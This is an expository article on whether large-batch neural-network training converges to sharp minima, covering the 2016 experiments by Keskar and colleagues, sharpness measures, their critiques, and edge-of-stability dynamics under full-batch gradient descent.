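# Whether large-batch training converges to sharp minima, and how it can be steered towards flatter ones

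## What are sharp and flat minima, and where does batch size come in?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it makes few errors on a set of examples. The usual methods do this in many small steps, each computed from a random sample of the examples, called the batch. Batch size depends partly on hardware, but it also seems to affect which solution the training reaches. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) reported that large batches lead to "sharp" minima, where a small change to the weights raises the error steeply, and that the resulting networks do worse on new data. The paper left five questions open. Understanding them requires knowing how training works, how sharpness is measured, and why sharpness might matter.

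### The SGD update and its noise

Let w stand for the full list of weights. For training example i, the loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of L with respect to each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small move the opposite way lowers the loss. An exact gradient takes a pass through the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with an estimate: at each step it draws a batch of B examples, averages their gradients, and applies the update

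w ← w − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), with the sum running over the batch.

The factor η is the learning rate. If B = n, the estimate is exact and the method is full-batch gradient descent. In 2016, batches of 32 to 512 examples were typical, according to Keskar and colleagues.

Gradient noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient over the whole training set. It averages to zero because every example is equally likely to be drawn. If the examples in a batch are drawn independently and single-example gradients have variance σ², the noise in a batch of B examples has variance σ²/B. Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the noise's standard deviation, just as polling 4,000 people instead of 1,000 halves an opinion poll's margin of error.

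Real training usually draws without replacement, which changes the formula slightly. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the exact covariance for a fixed training set:

(1/B)(1 − B/n) · S

Here S is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. In the proof, the batch average is a sum over all n examples, each multiplied by an indicator that is 1 if the example is in the batch and 0 if not. The indicators have a slight negative correlation, since one example's presence leaves less room for the others, and this produces the factor (1 − B/n). The noise is therefore zero at B = n. When the batch is a small part of the training set, the factor is close to 1 and the variance falls roughly as 1/B. With 50,000 training images, increasing the batch size from 256 to 5,000 cuts the variance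 by a factor of about 22. S does not depend on B, so a larger batch reduces the noise by the same proportion in every direction.

The effect of batch size also depends on the learning rate. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) compares two steps at learning rate η/2 and batch size B with one step at learning rate η and batch size 2B. Both use 2B examples and, to first order in η, move the weights by −η∇L on average. The noise adds a variance of η²σ²/(2B) to the movement in both cases. Doubling the batch size and the learning rate together therefore leaves SGD nearly unchanged, and the ratio η/B is a better guide to how noisy training is than B alone. The comparison is incomplete because it drops terms of order η², which is where the curvature of the loss appears. Still, a claim about the effect of large batches needs to specify whether the learning rate changed too.

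### Why engineers want large batches

SGD is sequential because each step needs the weights produced by the previous one. Within a step, though, the gradients of different examples do not depend on one another, so many processors can compute them at once. A larger batch can be split across more processors, and if each step also makes more progress, training needs fewer steps.

Meterez and colleagues write that training a leading language model can take up to several months, and that larger batches can cut the number of steps in proportion, up to a limit called the critical batch size. Min (2026) extrapolates in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that a model with 70 billion weights could need more than 20 years to get the best out of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) if it trained on them repeatedly with the small batches that suit such training. Training has moved towards large batches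 in practice. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) documents a run in which the batch grew in stages from about 1 million to about 25 million tokens.

Larger batches do not save time automatically. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) draws two conditions from earlier work: extra hardware must keep the time per step roughly constant, and the batch must stay below or near the critical size. Keskar and colleagues used a simple model of the trade-off. If small batches use the processors at 20% efficiency and batches ten times as large use them at full efficiency, a large-batch step processes ten times the examples at five times the efficiency, so it takes twice as long. Large batches then save time only if training finishes in less than half as many steps. The solution must also generalize well, which the 2016 results put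 in doubt.

### Measuring sharpness

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the slopes contain no information about the shape of the loss nearby. The second derivatives do. The Hessian H is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to weights i and j. For a small displacement δ away from a minimum,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its direction. Here, "sharpness" means the largest eigenvalue, λmax, unless another measure is named. Within this approximation, a displacement of length r raises the loss by at most ½λmax·r². The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. If every weight is perturbed by independent random noise with mean zero and variance s², the loss rises on average by ½s² times the trace.

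Sharpness (λmax) and the trace can differ greatly. In a network with a million weights, one eigenvalue of 100 and all the others at 0.001, the sharpness is 100 and the trace is about 1,100, so about 91% of the trace comes from directions that λmax doesn't measure. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews measurements showing that trained networks have a similar spectrum, with a few large outlying eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero.

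"Sharp" and "flat" are matters of degree, with no agreed threshold between them. Huang and Deng note that in networks with many more weights than the data require, the minima typically form connected manifolds, which are continuous sets of points that all have the lowest loss. The sketches of bowls and ravines in many papers suggest isolated points instead.

### A surface with two weights

The smallest example that shows all this is

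L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

One can read it as a network with two weights in series. An input of 1 is multiplied by a, then by b, and the target output is 1. The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the minima form a curve (a hyperbola with two branches) and not a point. The Hessian is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 2ab − 1 |
| **b** | 2ab − 1 | a² |

On the curve ab = 1, the off-diagonal entries equal 1 and the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the other equals the trace, a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change, and the other corresponds to the direction (b, a), straight across the valley. Sharpness equals the trace here because there is only one steep direction.

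| Minimum | Sharpness a² + b² | Loss after a step of 0.1 in the direction (b, a) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 |
| (2, ½) | 4.25 | 0.022 |
| (4, ¼) | 16.06 | 0.081 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.50 |

The flattest points are (1, 1) and its mirror image (−1, −1). Sharpness grows without limit further out along the curve. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves more generally that, for any loss that depends only on the product of two weights, sharpness at a minimum is (a² + b²) times the second derivative of the loss with respect to the product. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) extends the example to a chain of any number of weights. The Hessian also has a single non-zero eigenvalue at each minimum there, and the flattest minima are the balanced ones, in which all the weights have the same magnitude.

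Every point on the curve gives the same function, since the output depends only on ab. The network at (10, 0.1) is fifty times as sharp as the network at (1, 1), yet the two give identical outputs on all training and test data. This is the basis of a standard objection to using sharpness to explain test results. Some researchers therefore adjust the Hessian for the size of the weights before measuring sharpness, as in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026).

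### Why flat minima might generalise better

The classic argument, from *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), is about the number of bits needed to write a network down. A shorter version appeared earlier in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the weights to someone who already knows the architecture. If a weight can be off by ±Δ without harm, the sender can halve the range of possible values, transmit one bit to indicate which half contains the weight, and repeat until the remaining interval fits inside that margin. This takes about −log₂ Δ bits plus a constant, and the length of the full message is the sum over all the weights. At a sharp minimum the margins are narrow, so the message is long. If the loss may rise by ε, a weight with curvature λ has a margin of √(2ε/λ), so each fourfold increase in curvature adds one bit.

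The second half of the argument is the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to describe the model itself. A network that can be described in few bits can't store many quirks of its training set, so what it has learned is more likely to be a regularity that also holds for new examples.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training method that penalises the number of bits along with the error. In one test they trained ten pairs of small networks on 200 noisy points, a task on which even the best possible classifier gets 9.27% wrong. Ordinary training exceeded that error rate by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and the new method by at most 0.25. This is decent evidence that looking for flatness can help a small network on noisy data, but the test did not examine the effect of batch size.

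The argument supports λmax less than it first appears to. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness by the volume of a box around the weights within which the network's outputs barely change. On the curve ab = 1, a can change ten times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1) for the same effect on the output, but b can change only a tenth as much. Specifying a therefore takes fewer bits, and specifying b takes that many more. The total is the same all along the curve, while λmax ranges from 2 to infinity.

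A deeper problem is that the classical theory assumes different weights always give different models, which is false for neural networks, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. In their corrected version, the leading term in the description length comes from degeneracy, roughly the extent of the directions along which nothing changes, rather than from the curvature of the other directions. The two-weight surface shows why. Around an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in two dimensions, the area in which the loss stays below ε shrinks in proportion to ε, but around a stretch of the valley ab = 1 it shrinks only in proportion to √ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore removes 99% of the bowl's area and 90% of the valley's. When ε is small enough, this difference outweighs any fixed difference in curvature. Huang and Deng call the link between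 flatness and generalisation a heuristic, which seems about right.

### The five questions

Keskar and colleagues proposed that batch size affects sharpness through gradient noise. The noise keeps pushing the weights away from the bottom of a valley, and a push of a given size raises the loss more in a sharp valley than in a flat one. In their account, small batches produce enough noise to drive the weights out of sharp valleys and towards flatter ones, where they stay. With a large batch, the noise is too weak to do this, so the weights settle in the sharp valley they entered.

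They had numerical evidence for this picture but no proof. In plain words, their questions were:

- **(a)** Can one prove that large-batch training typically ends at sharp minima?
- **(b)** How common are sharp minima compared with flat ones?
- **(c)** Can one design network architectures that suit large-batch training?
- **(d)** Can one choose the starting weights so that large-batch training succeeds?
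- **(e)** Can changes to the algorithm, or "regulatory means", steer large-batch training away from sharp minima?

If minima form continuous curves and surfaces, we cannot count them, so the answer to question (b) depends on what we measure instead. If we measure length, almost all of the curve ab = 1 is sharper than any fixed limit. But the curve is flattest where the two weights are equal, which is not an unusual place to start training.

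The word "regulatory" in question (e) refers to regularisation, not law. Regularisation covers measures that discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Keskar and colleagues tried several remedies of this kind. One was data augmentation, which adds shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images and, in their words, "leads to regularization of the network". Another, conservative training, takes several steps on each batch with a penalty for moving far from the current weights. They also considered targeting sharpness directly by minimising the worst loss within a small distance of the weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves, but in 2016 they judged that an exact version would take too much computation.

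## What did the 2016 experiments find?

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with small batches and again with large ones, then compared the minima. Small batches had 256 examples, and large batches had 10% of the training set, which was 5,000 or 6,000 examples for the image datasets and about 72,000 for the speech dataset. They trained each network five times at each batch size, starting from different random weights, and continued every run until the loss stopped improving.

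Two of the networks, F1 and F2, were fully connected, so each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. F1 learned to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and F2 learned to sort recorded speech into 1,973 classes (TIMIT). The other four were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. C1 and the deeper C2 classified small photographs into 10 categories (CIFAR-10). C3 and C4 had the same designs but classified photographs into 100 categories (CIFAR-100). The optimiser was Adam, a variant of SGD that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Large-batch runs with other optimisers, including plain SGD, gave similar results.

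### The sharpness formula

Hessian eigenvalues were too expensive for them to compute, so they measured how far the loss can climb inside a small box around the solution:

φ = 100 × [max L(w + δ) − L(w)] / [1 + L(w)]

The maximum is taken over all displacements δ that move each weight wᵢ by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1), with ε set to 0.001 or 0.0005. Adding 1 to |wᵢ| lets weights near zero move as well. The search stopped after ten iterations of a standard optimisation algorithm, so the true maximum may be higher than the value it found.

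With C2 and ε = 0.001, φ was 8.68 for small batches and 925 for large ones. A φ of 925 means the loss rose by at least 9.25. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). So shifting each weight by little more than 0.001 gave a network with almost perfect training accuracy a far higher loss than guessing would. At the small-batch solution, the worst shift found raised the loss by only about 0.09.

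If the loss were exactly quadratic inside the box, halving ε would divide φ by four. For C2 the factors are 4.2 (small batch) and 5.3 (large batch), but for the other networks they range from 1.5 to 4.8, so φ is only loosely related to λmax. The maximum might also lie in a few unusual directions, so the search was repeated in random 100-dimensional slices of the weight space. The large-batch minima were still sharper there, but the contrast was smaller. For C2, φ was 0.95 with small batches and 25 with large ones.

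### Accuracy and sharpness

| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | φ, small batch | φ, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (MNIST) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205 |
| F2 (TIMIT) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 311 |
| C1 (CIFAR-10) | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| C2 (CIFAR-10) | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925 |
| C3 (CIFAR-100) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| C4 (CIFAR-100) | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

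Training accuracy hardly differed between the batch sizes. On C2, for instance, both averaged 99.99%. F2 is a partial exception. Its large-batch runs averaged 98.35% and varied by about two points, so some of its shortfall on test data may come from runs that had not finished fitting. Test accuracy did not peak and then decline during training, as it does in the usual kind of overfitting, so stopping the large-batch runs early would not have helped.

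In all six networks, the large batch gave a sharper minimum and a lower test accuracy, but a greater increase in sharpness didn't always come with a greater loss of accuracy. On F1 the large-batch minimum was 167 times as sharp as the small-batch one and its accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower, while on C3 it was 9 times as sharp and 3.1 points less accurate. Comparing different networks on different data is a crude test, but it gives no sign that a given increase in sharpness lowers accuracy by a fixed amount.

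When Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss around the large-batch solutions they called sharp, it rose steeply along only about 5% of the dimensions and stayed fairly flat along most of the others.

### How the runs diverged

While the loss was still high, both batch sizes passed through regions of similar sharpness. As the loss fell, sharpness rose quickly in the large-batch runs, but in the small-batch runs it stayed roughly level and then declined. The small-batch solutions ended 3 to 10 times further from the starting weights than the large-batch ones. Keskar and colleagues took this as support for the idea that small-batch training explores the loss surface, while large-batch training settles in the minimum nearest its starting point.

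They also varied the batch size more finely on two networks. Test accuracy dropped markedly when batches exceeded about 500 examples on C1 and about 15,000 on F2. Sharpness also rose with batch size, but more slowly beyond roughly the same thresholds, which counts slightly against the view that accuracy falls because sharpness rises.

The warm-start experiment is their most direct evidence about the path of training. They trained a network with batches of 256 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and saved the weights after each one. They then trained from each of the 100 saved points for another 100 epochs with the large batch. Runs from the first few points ended in sharp minima and did no better on test data than ordinary large-batch training. Runs from later points reached flatter minima and were more accurate.

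So large-batch training does not leave a flat region for a sharp one. It is harder to tell whether small-batch noise had first driven the weights out of a sharp valley, because a network that is already accurate has little left to learn, and further large-batch training would tend to preserve its accuracy and flatness however they arose.

### Three remedies

The team then tried to improve large-batch training. Data augmentation used mirror images, rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to a fifth of the image's size. Conservative training took three Adam steps per batch with the penalty (λ/2)‖w − w_k‖², where w_k are the weights before those steps and λ (here the penalty strength, not an eigenvalue) was 0.001. The table gives large-batch test accuracy, with φ at ε = 0.001 in brackets.

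| Network | No remedy | Data augmentation | Conservative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.81% (205) | not tried | 98.12% (232) |
| F2 | 59.45% (311) | not tried | 61.94% (928) |
| C1 | 77.26% (707) | 82.50% (232) | 78.41% (520) |
| C2 | 87.26% (925) | 90.26% (469) | 88.50% (632) |
| C3 | 46.45% (259) | 53.03% (104) | 45.98% (338) |
| C4 | 57.81% (422) | 65.88% (271) | 62.51% (355) |

Augmentation raised large-batch accuracy by 3 to 8 points, which largely closed the generalisation gap. Small-batch training with the same augmentation reached 83.63%, 89.82%, 54.55% and 63.05% on C1 to C4, so the large batch still trailed on C1 and C3 but was slightly ahead on C2 and clearly ahead on C4. The large-batch minima were still sharp. Their sharpness fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.1, but remained several times to dozens of times above the small-batch values in the first table.

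Conservative training helped five of the six networks and slightly hurt C3. F2 was unusual because its accuracy rose by 2.5 points while its sharpness tripled, which should not happen if sharpness is the main cause of the gap.

The third remedy was robust training. The experiments tested two methods that guard against changes in the data and need less computation than the worst-loss method. Adversarial training adds examples altered to exploit the network's sensitivities, and stability training aims to make outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. Neither improved test accuracy or reduced sharpness. Penalising sharpness in the weights themselves therefore remained untested.

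### Learning rates, steps and batch normalisation

The experiments varied batch size and measured sharpness and accuracy. They can show that batch size affects both, but not that it affects accuracy through sharpness. Even the effect of batch size is hard to isolate, because other things changed with it or stayed fixed when they arguably should have changed.

The main concern is that Keskar and colleagues may not have tuned the learning rate for each batch size. Their 2016 paper gives no learning rates and describes no tuning. They later released code for some of the figures, and a copy of one script, *plot_parametric_plot.py*, trains C1 to C4 with Adam's default settings at both batch sizes. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) also describes the learning rate as the same for both. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 5,000 at a fixed learning rate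 cuts the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) by a factor of about 20. A fairer comparison would have used the best learning rate for each batch size, as some later studies did.

The number of updates also differed. The script runs 20 epochs in both cases, which on 50,000 images means 3,920 updates with batches of 256 and 200 with batches of 5,000. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than roughly η per update, so 200 updates can't move it much further than 200η. Small-batch solutions could therefore end further from the start because they took more steps, even if there was no valley to escape. The runs behind the paper's main results had no fixed limit on epochs, which should reduce this problem. But a flat-looking loss curve is a weak stopping rule, because *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* found that large batches can need thousands of epochs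 before performance stops improving, even on MNIST.

A third difference comes from batch normalisation, which all six networks used. It rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch, so changing the batch size also changes the function being trained. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* cites earlier evidence that computing these statistics over larger batches can itself lower test accuracy, and suggests this as an alternative explanation of the 2016 results.

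### What straight-line plots can hide

The best-known plots from the 2016 paper show the loss along the straight line through a small-batch and a large-batch solution. The valley around the large-batch solution looks far narrower than the one around the small-batch solution. It also looks far narrower in a plot along a curved path between the two.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, showed that such a plot can easily reverse. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192. Without weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every update, the plot looked like the 2016 ones, with a wide small-batch valley and a narrow large-batch one. With weight decay, the large-batch valley was the wide one. The small batch had the better test accuracy in both cases.

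The size of the weights explains this. With batch normalisation, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant c leaves the output unchanged, so the loss satisfies L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating twice gives H(cw) = H(w)/c², where H is the Hessian. Halving the weights therefore quadruples the curvature without changing what the network computes. Small-batch training makes 64 times as many updates per epoch in this experiment. Without weight decay, the weights grow during training, so the small-batch weights end up larger and their minimum looks flatter. With weight decay, the extra updates shrink the weights more, so the small-batch weights end up smaller and their minimum looks sharper.

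This problem affects φ as well as the plots. The box in the definition of φ grows with |wᵢ| + 1, but most weights in a network are much smaller than 1, so the box is nearly the same size whatever their scale. On the two-weight surface ½(ab − 1)², φ is about nine times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), though both networks compute the same function. If the small-batch weights in the 2016 experiments had been 3 to 10 times as large as the large-batch ones, in line with the distances they travelled, rescaling alone could have produced a 9- to 100-fold difference in curvature, which is about what the paper found. The real ratio of weight sizes was probably smaller, since the starting weights contribute to the size of both, but the paper does not report it.

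Li and colleagues proposed a correction called filter normalisation. It draws a random direction in weight space and rescales each filter's part of it to the size of that filter in the trained network, so that a step in that direction changes every filter by the same proportion. In the corrected plots, the large-batch minima still looked sharper, but only modestly. They also had higher test error. On a 56-layer network, moving from batches of 128 to 4,096 added 4.7 to 5.7 points of test error, depending on the optimiser and weight decay.

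Straight-line plots have also encouraged the idea that solutions lie in separate valleys. Swapping two neurons along with their connections gives an identical network at a different point in weight space, so two trained networks can appear to have a barrier between them just because their neurons are in a different order. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, reduced this problem by continuing a single run. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000 and then for 25,000 more with batches of 32. They found no barrier in the loss along the straight line between the two endpoints, although the loss jumped at the switch and accuracy ended about one point higher, which might suggest a move to a better valley. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes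 Tell Us?*, plotted the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones under many training set-ups and found that the shape of the curve did not indicate changes in test accuracy.

### The trend in later measurements

Measurements other than φ and the plots also link larger batches to sharper minima. Sagun and colleagues computed the full Hessian of a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, with batches of 10 or 512. The large batch gave larger top eigenvalues, even with the same learning rate and number of updates. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports the same trend in basin volumes on MNIST.

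Sharpness is less closely linked to accuracy. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, directly computed the Hessian's top eigenvalue for a network trained on CIFAR-10. As the batch size increased from 256 to 2,048, this eigenvalue rose from 3.34 to 80.18, while test accuracy fell only from 78.54% to 77.31%. Accuracy was highest, at 79.25%, with a batch size of 512, even though the minimum there was five times as sharp as at 256.

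*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) separates the effect of batch size from ordinary variation between runs. On a 20-layer network, raising the batch size from 32 to 8,192 increased λmax from 94 to 613 and widened the gap between test and training loss from 0.229 to 0.399. But among 20 runs with the same batch size that differed only in random seed, sharpness and the gap showed no correlation. A sample of 20 has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, so it could easily have missed a weaker one.

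## Can it be proved that full-batch training ends at sharp minima?

Full-batch gradient descent is the extreme case of large-batch training and the easiest to analyse. It has no gradient noise, so the starting weights and the learning rate determine the entire run. If a lack of noise is enough to make training converge to sharp minima, full-batch training should do so.

### The 2/η threshold

Suppose the weights are already close to a minimum, at a distance x from it along an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature λ. The loss in that direction is ½λx² and its slope is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

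x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. If λ is positive and below 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and the error shrinks. If λ is above 2/η, the factor is less than −1, so the weights jump across the valley and land further away each time. In the quadratic approximation the eigenvector directions do not affect one another, so the steepest one decides the outcome. Unless a step happens to land exactly on the minimum, gradient descent can settle there only if

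λmax ≤ 2/η

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate the rule in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a bowl whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the threshold is 22.2 and training converges. At η = 0.11, the threshold is 18.2 and training diverges, although the error in the gentler direction keeps shrinking. Momentum, which adds part of the previous update to each new one, changes the threshold to 3.8/η in the common Polyak form at a strength of 0.9.

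On the two-weight surface ½(ab − 1)², the threshold is 5 at η = 0.4 and 3.33 at η = 0.6. The table shows the factor by which each step multiplies a small error across the valley.

| Minimum | Sharpness | Factor at η = 0.4 | Factor at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (2, ½) | 4.25 | −0.7 | −1.55 |
| (4, ¼) | 16.06 | −5.4 | −8.6 |

The minimum at (2, ½) is stable at the lower learning rate and unstable at the higher one, while (1, 1) is stable at both.

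Gradient descent can be unstable at first and still converge. If it starts at (2, 0.51) with η = 0.6, ab swings above and below 1 by growing amounts, and the loss climbs from 0.0002 to 0.31 in nine steps. Then the swings die down, and the weights settle near (1.42, 0.70), where the sharpness is 2.52. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Infinitesimal steps would leave a² − b² unchanged, but large swings shrink it. The minimum with a given a² − b² has sharpness √((a² − b²)² + 4), so the oscillation moves the weights along the valley to a flatter minimum.

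Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*. Their networks are chains of single weights trained on the squared loss, a family that includes this surface. At each point of a run, they consider the minimum that training would reach if it continued in infinitesimal steps. From a large set of starting points, the sharpness of that minimum never increases. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes the same effect in networks with whole layers of weights, where sustained oscillation evens out the layers and smaller, stable steps mostly do not.

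### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The threshold caps the final sharpness, but it doesn't imply that training reaches the cap. The run above ended at 2.52, below its cap of 3.33. From a start at (½, ½), the two weights stay equal by symmetry, so training ends at (1, 1) with a sharpness of 2, even at η = 0.01, where the cap is 200. A proof that full-batch training ends at sharp minima must therefore also show that something raises sharpness until it reaches the cap.

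Cohen and colleagues found such a tendency when they trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and measured λmax throughout. While λmax was below 2/η, it kept rising, apart from brief dips that came mostly early in training. They call this progressive sharpening. When λmax crossed 2/η, the weights began to oscillate more and more widely along the steepest direction, just as on a quadratic. In a run at η = 0.01, the loss spiked about 215 steps after the crossing. Training did not diverge. It entered a regime they call the edge of stability, in which λmax hovers at or just above 2/η and the loss fluctuates over short periods but falls in the long run.

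The pattern held for eleven architectures trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, for three standard image networks trained on the full dataset, and for a Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) trained on text. In the most telling experiment, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, which raised the cap on sharpness from 200 to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new cap. So without the limit set by the learning rate, sharpness would have kept rising.

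When they trained a 19-layer image network in nearly infinitesimal steps, sharpness rose from about 6 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below the threshold of 2/η throughout would require a learning rate η under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. Both procedures use the full batch, so a lack of noise can't by itself determine how sharp the final minimum is. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) sets out to explain why sharpness levels off below 2/η with smaller batches.

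### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain the edge of stability in *Self-Stabilization*. Their argument starts at a point where λmax has just reached 2/η. Let x be the displacement from that point along the steepest direction, and let y = λmax − 2/η. The constant α = −∇L · ∇λmax is positive if going downhill raises the sharpness, and the constant β = ‖∇λmax‖² measures how quickly sharpness changes with position. Training then runs in a cycle.

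1. **Sharpening.** While x is small, each step moves the weights by about −η∇L, which raises the sharpness by ηα.
2. **Growing oscillation.** The curvature is now 2/η + y, so each step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy). Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. **The cubic term.** The displacement adds about ½λmax·x² to the loss. Since λmax varies from place to place, the gradient of this term has a component ½x²∇λmax, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Gradient descent moves against it and lowers the sharpness by ½ηβx² per step.
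4. **Return to stability.** When x² exceeds 2α/β, this push outweighs the sharpening. Eventually y turns negative, x shrinks, and sharpening takes over again.

Together these give two equations:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

Sharpness and the oscillation during training behave like prey and predators in the classic population model. The oscillation grows when sharpness is too high, and a large oscillation brings sharpness down.

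This also explains why the loss keeps falling. The feedback controls movement along the steepest direction and along ∇λmax, but leaves all other directions free. Damian and colleagues show that, apart from the oscillation, training follows the path of gradient descent on L with the constraint λmax ≤ 2/η. After each step, this constrained procedure moves the weights to the nearest allowed point, which to leading order removes the part of the step that would raise the sharpness. The loss falls steadily along the constrained path. The oscillation raises the actual loss above this by about x²/η, which produces the spikes.

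Their theorem makes the match precise, with small error terms, under these assumptions:

- Progressive sharpening occurs at every point of the constrained path (α > 0), and ∇L is not close to perpendicular to ∇λmax.
- Only one direction is unstable. The second-largest eigenvalue stays below c/η for some constant c less than 2.
- The third derivatives of the loss are bounded and do not change too quickly.
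- The remaining directions are well behaved. In particular, the Hessian has no strongly negative eigenvalues.

The first assumption, that sharpness rises, matters most here because a proof about sharp minima would have to establish it. The theorem explains only why the rise stops at the cap.

The guarantee also covers only on the order of 1/ε steps, where ε = η√α. One turn of the cycle takes about 4.4/ε steps when the swings are small. For example, if sharpness naturally rises by 0.1 per step at η = 0.01, a turn takes about 140 steps. The theorem therefore covers a limited number of turns, and Damian and colleagues say that it does not prove convergence to a minimum.

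In their experiments, the equations closely tracked real training for a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer, all trained on squared error. The smoothness assumption failed in some other runs, especially with logistic loss, which required a more general set of equations. Later tests have found further departures from the simplified cycle. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) measured this cycle on a small network with one unstable direction. The average of x² over a cycle was within 0.3% of the predicted value, but the cycles spiralled inward instead of closing, and each took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as predicted.

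Usually several eigenvalues reach the threshold in turn, which the theorem excludes. *Edge Flow* (2026) reports that sharpness then settles somewhat above 2/η. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) analyses this case by writing the loss as g + εh, where g is a steep valley with a level floor, εh is a slight slope along the floor, and ε, a separate quantity here, is the strength of that slope. As ε goes to zero, gradient descent slides down h along the floor but stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, however many directions are at the threshold. At ε = 0.01, the oscillation, the self-stabilising cycle and the slide take on the order of 1, 10 and 100 steps respectively. The derivation matches terms in an expansion without bounding the remainder, so Berthier calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence. They also assume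 that the limiting path stays within the 2/η cap, and he notes artificial examples in which it does not.

### Proofs that sharpness rises

Progressive sharpening can be proved, rather than assumed, in a few simple models. The most instructive is in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Their network receives a useful input, which varies little and equals the answer, and a useless input, which varies widely and is unrelated to the answer. The network multiplies each input by its own weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a shared output weight. To fit the useful input, training has to increase the shared weight, which also makes the output more sensitive to errors in the weight on the useless input. The sharpness is always between 1 and 1.12 times the product of the useless input's variance and the square of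 the shared weight, so it rises as the network learns to fit the useful input.

Here Liu and colleagues prove that, over a whole run, the loss converges to zero, the sharpness never falls below 1.1/η, and its limit is at most 2/η. For a smaller set of starting points, they also prove that sharpness first climbs above 2.37/η and then falls back to nearly 2/η or lower. This comes close to answering question (a) with a proof that full-batch training ends near the cap. But the proof limits how large the weight on the useless input can become, and it requires starting weights chosen to suit the learning rate. The sharpness at those starting weights is already at least 1.1/η, so the model does not explain a rise from 6 to over 2,000.

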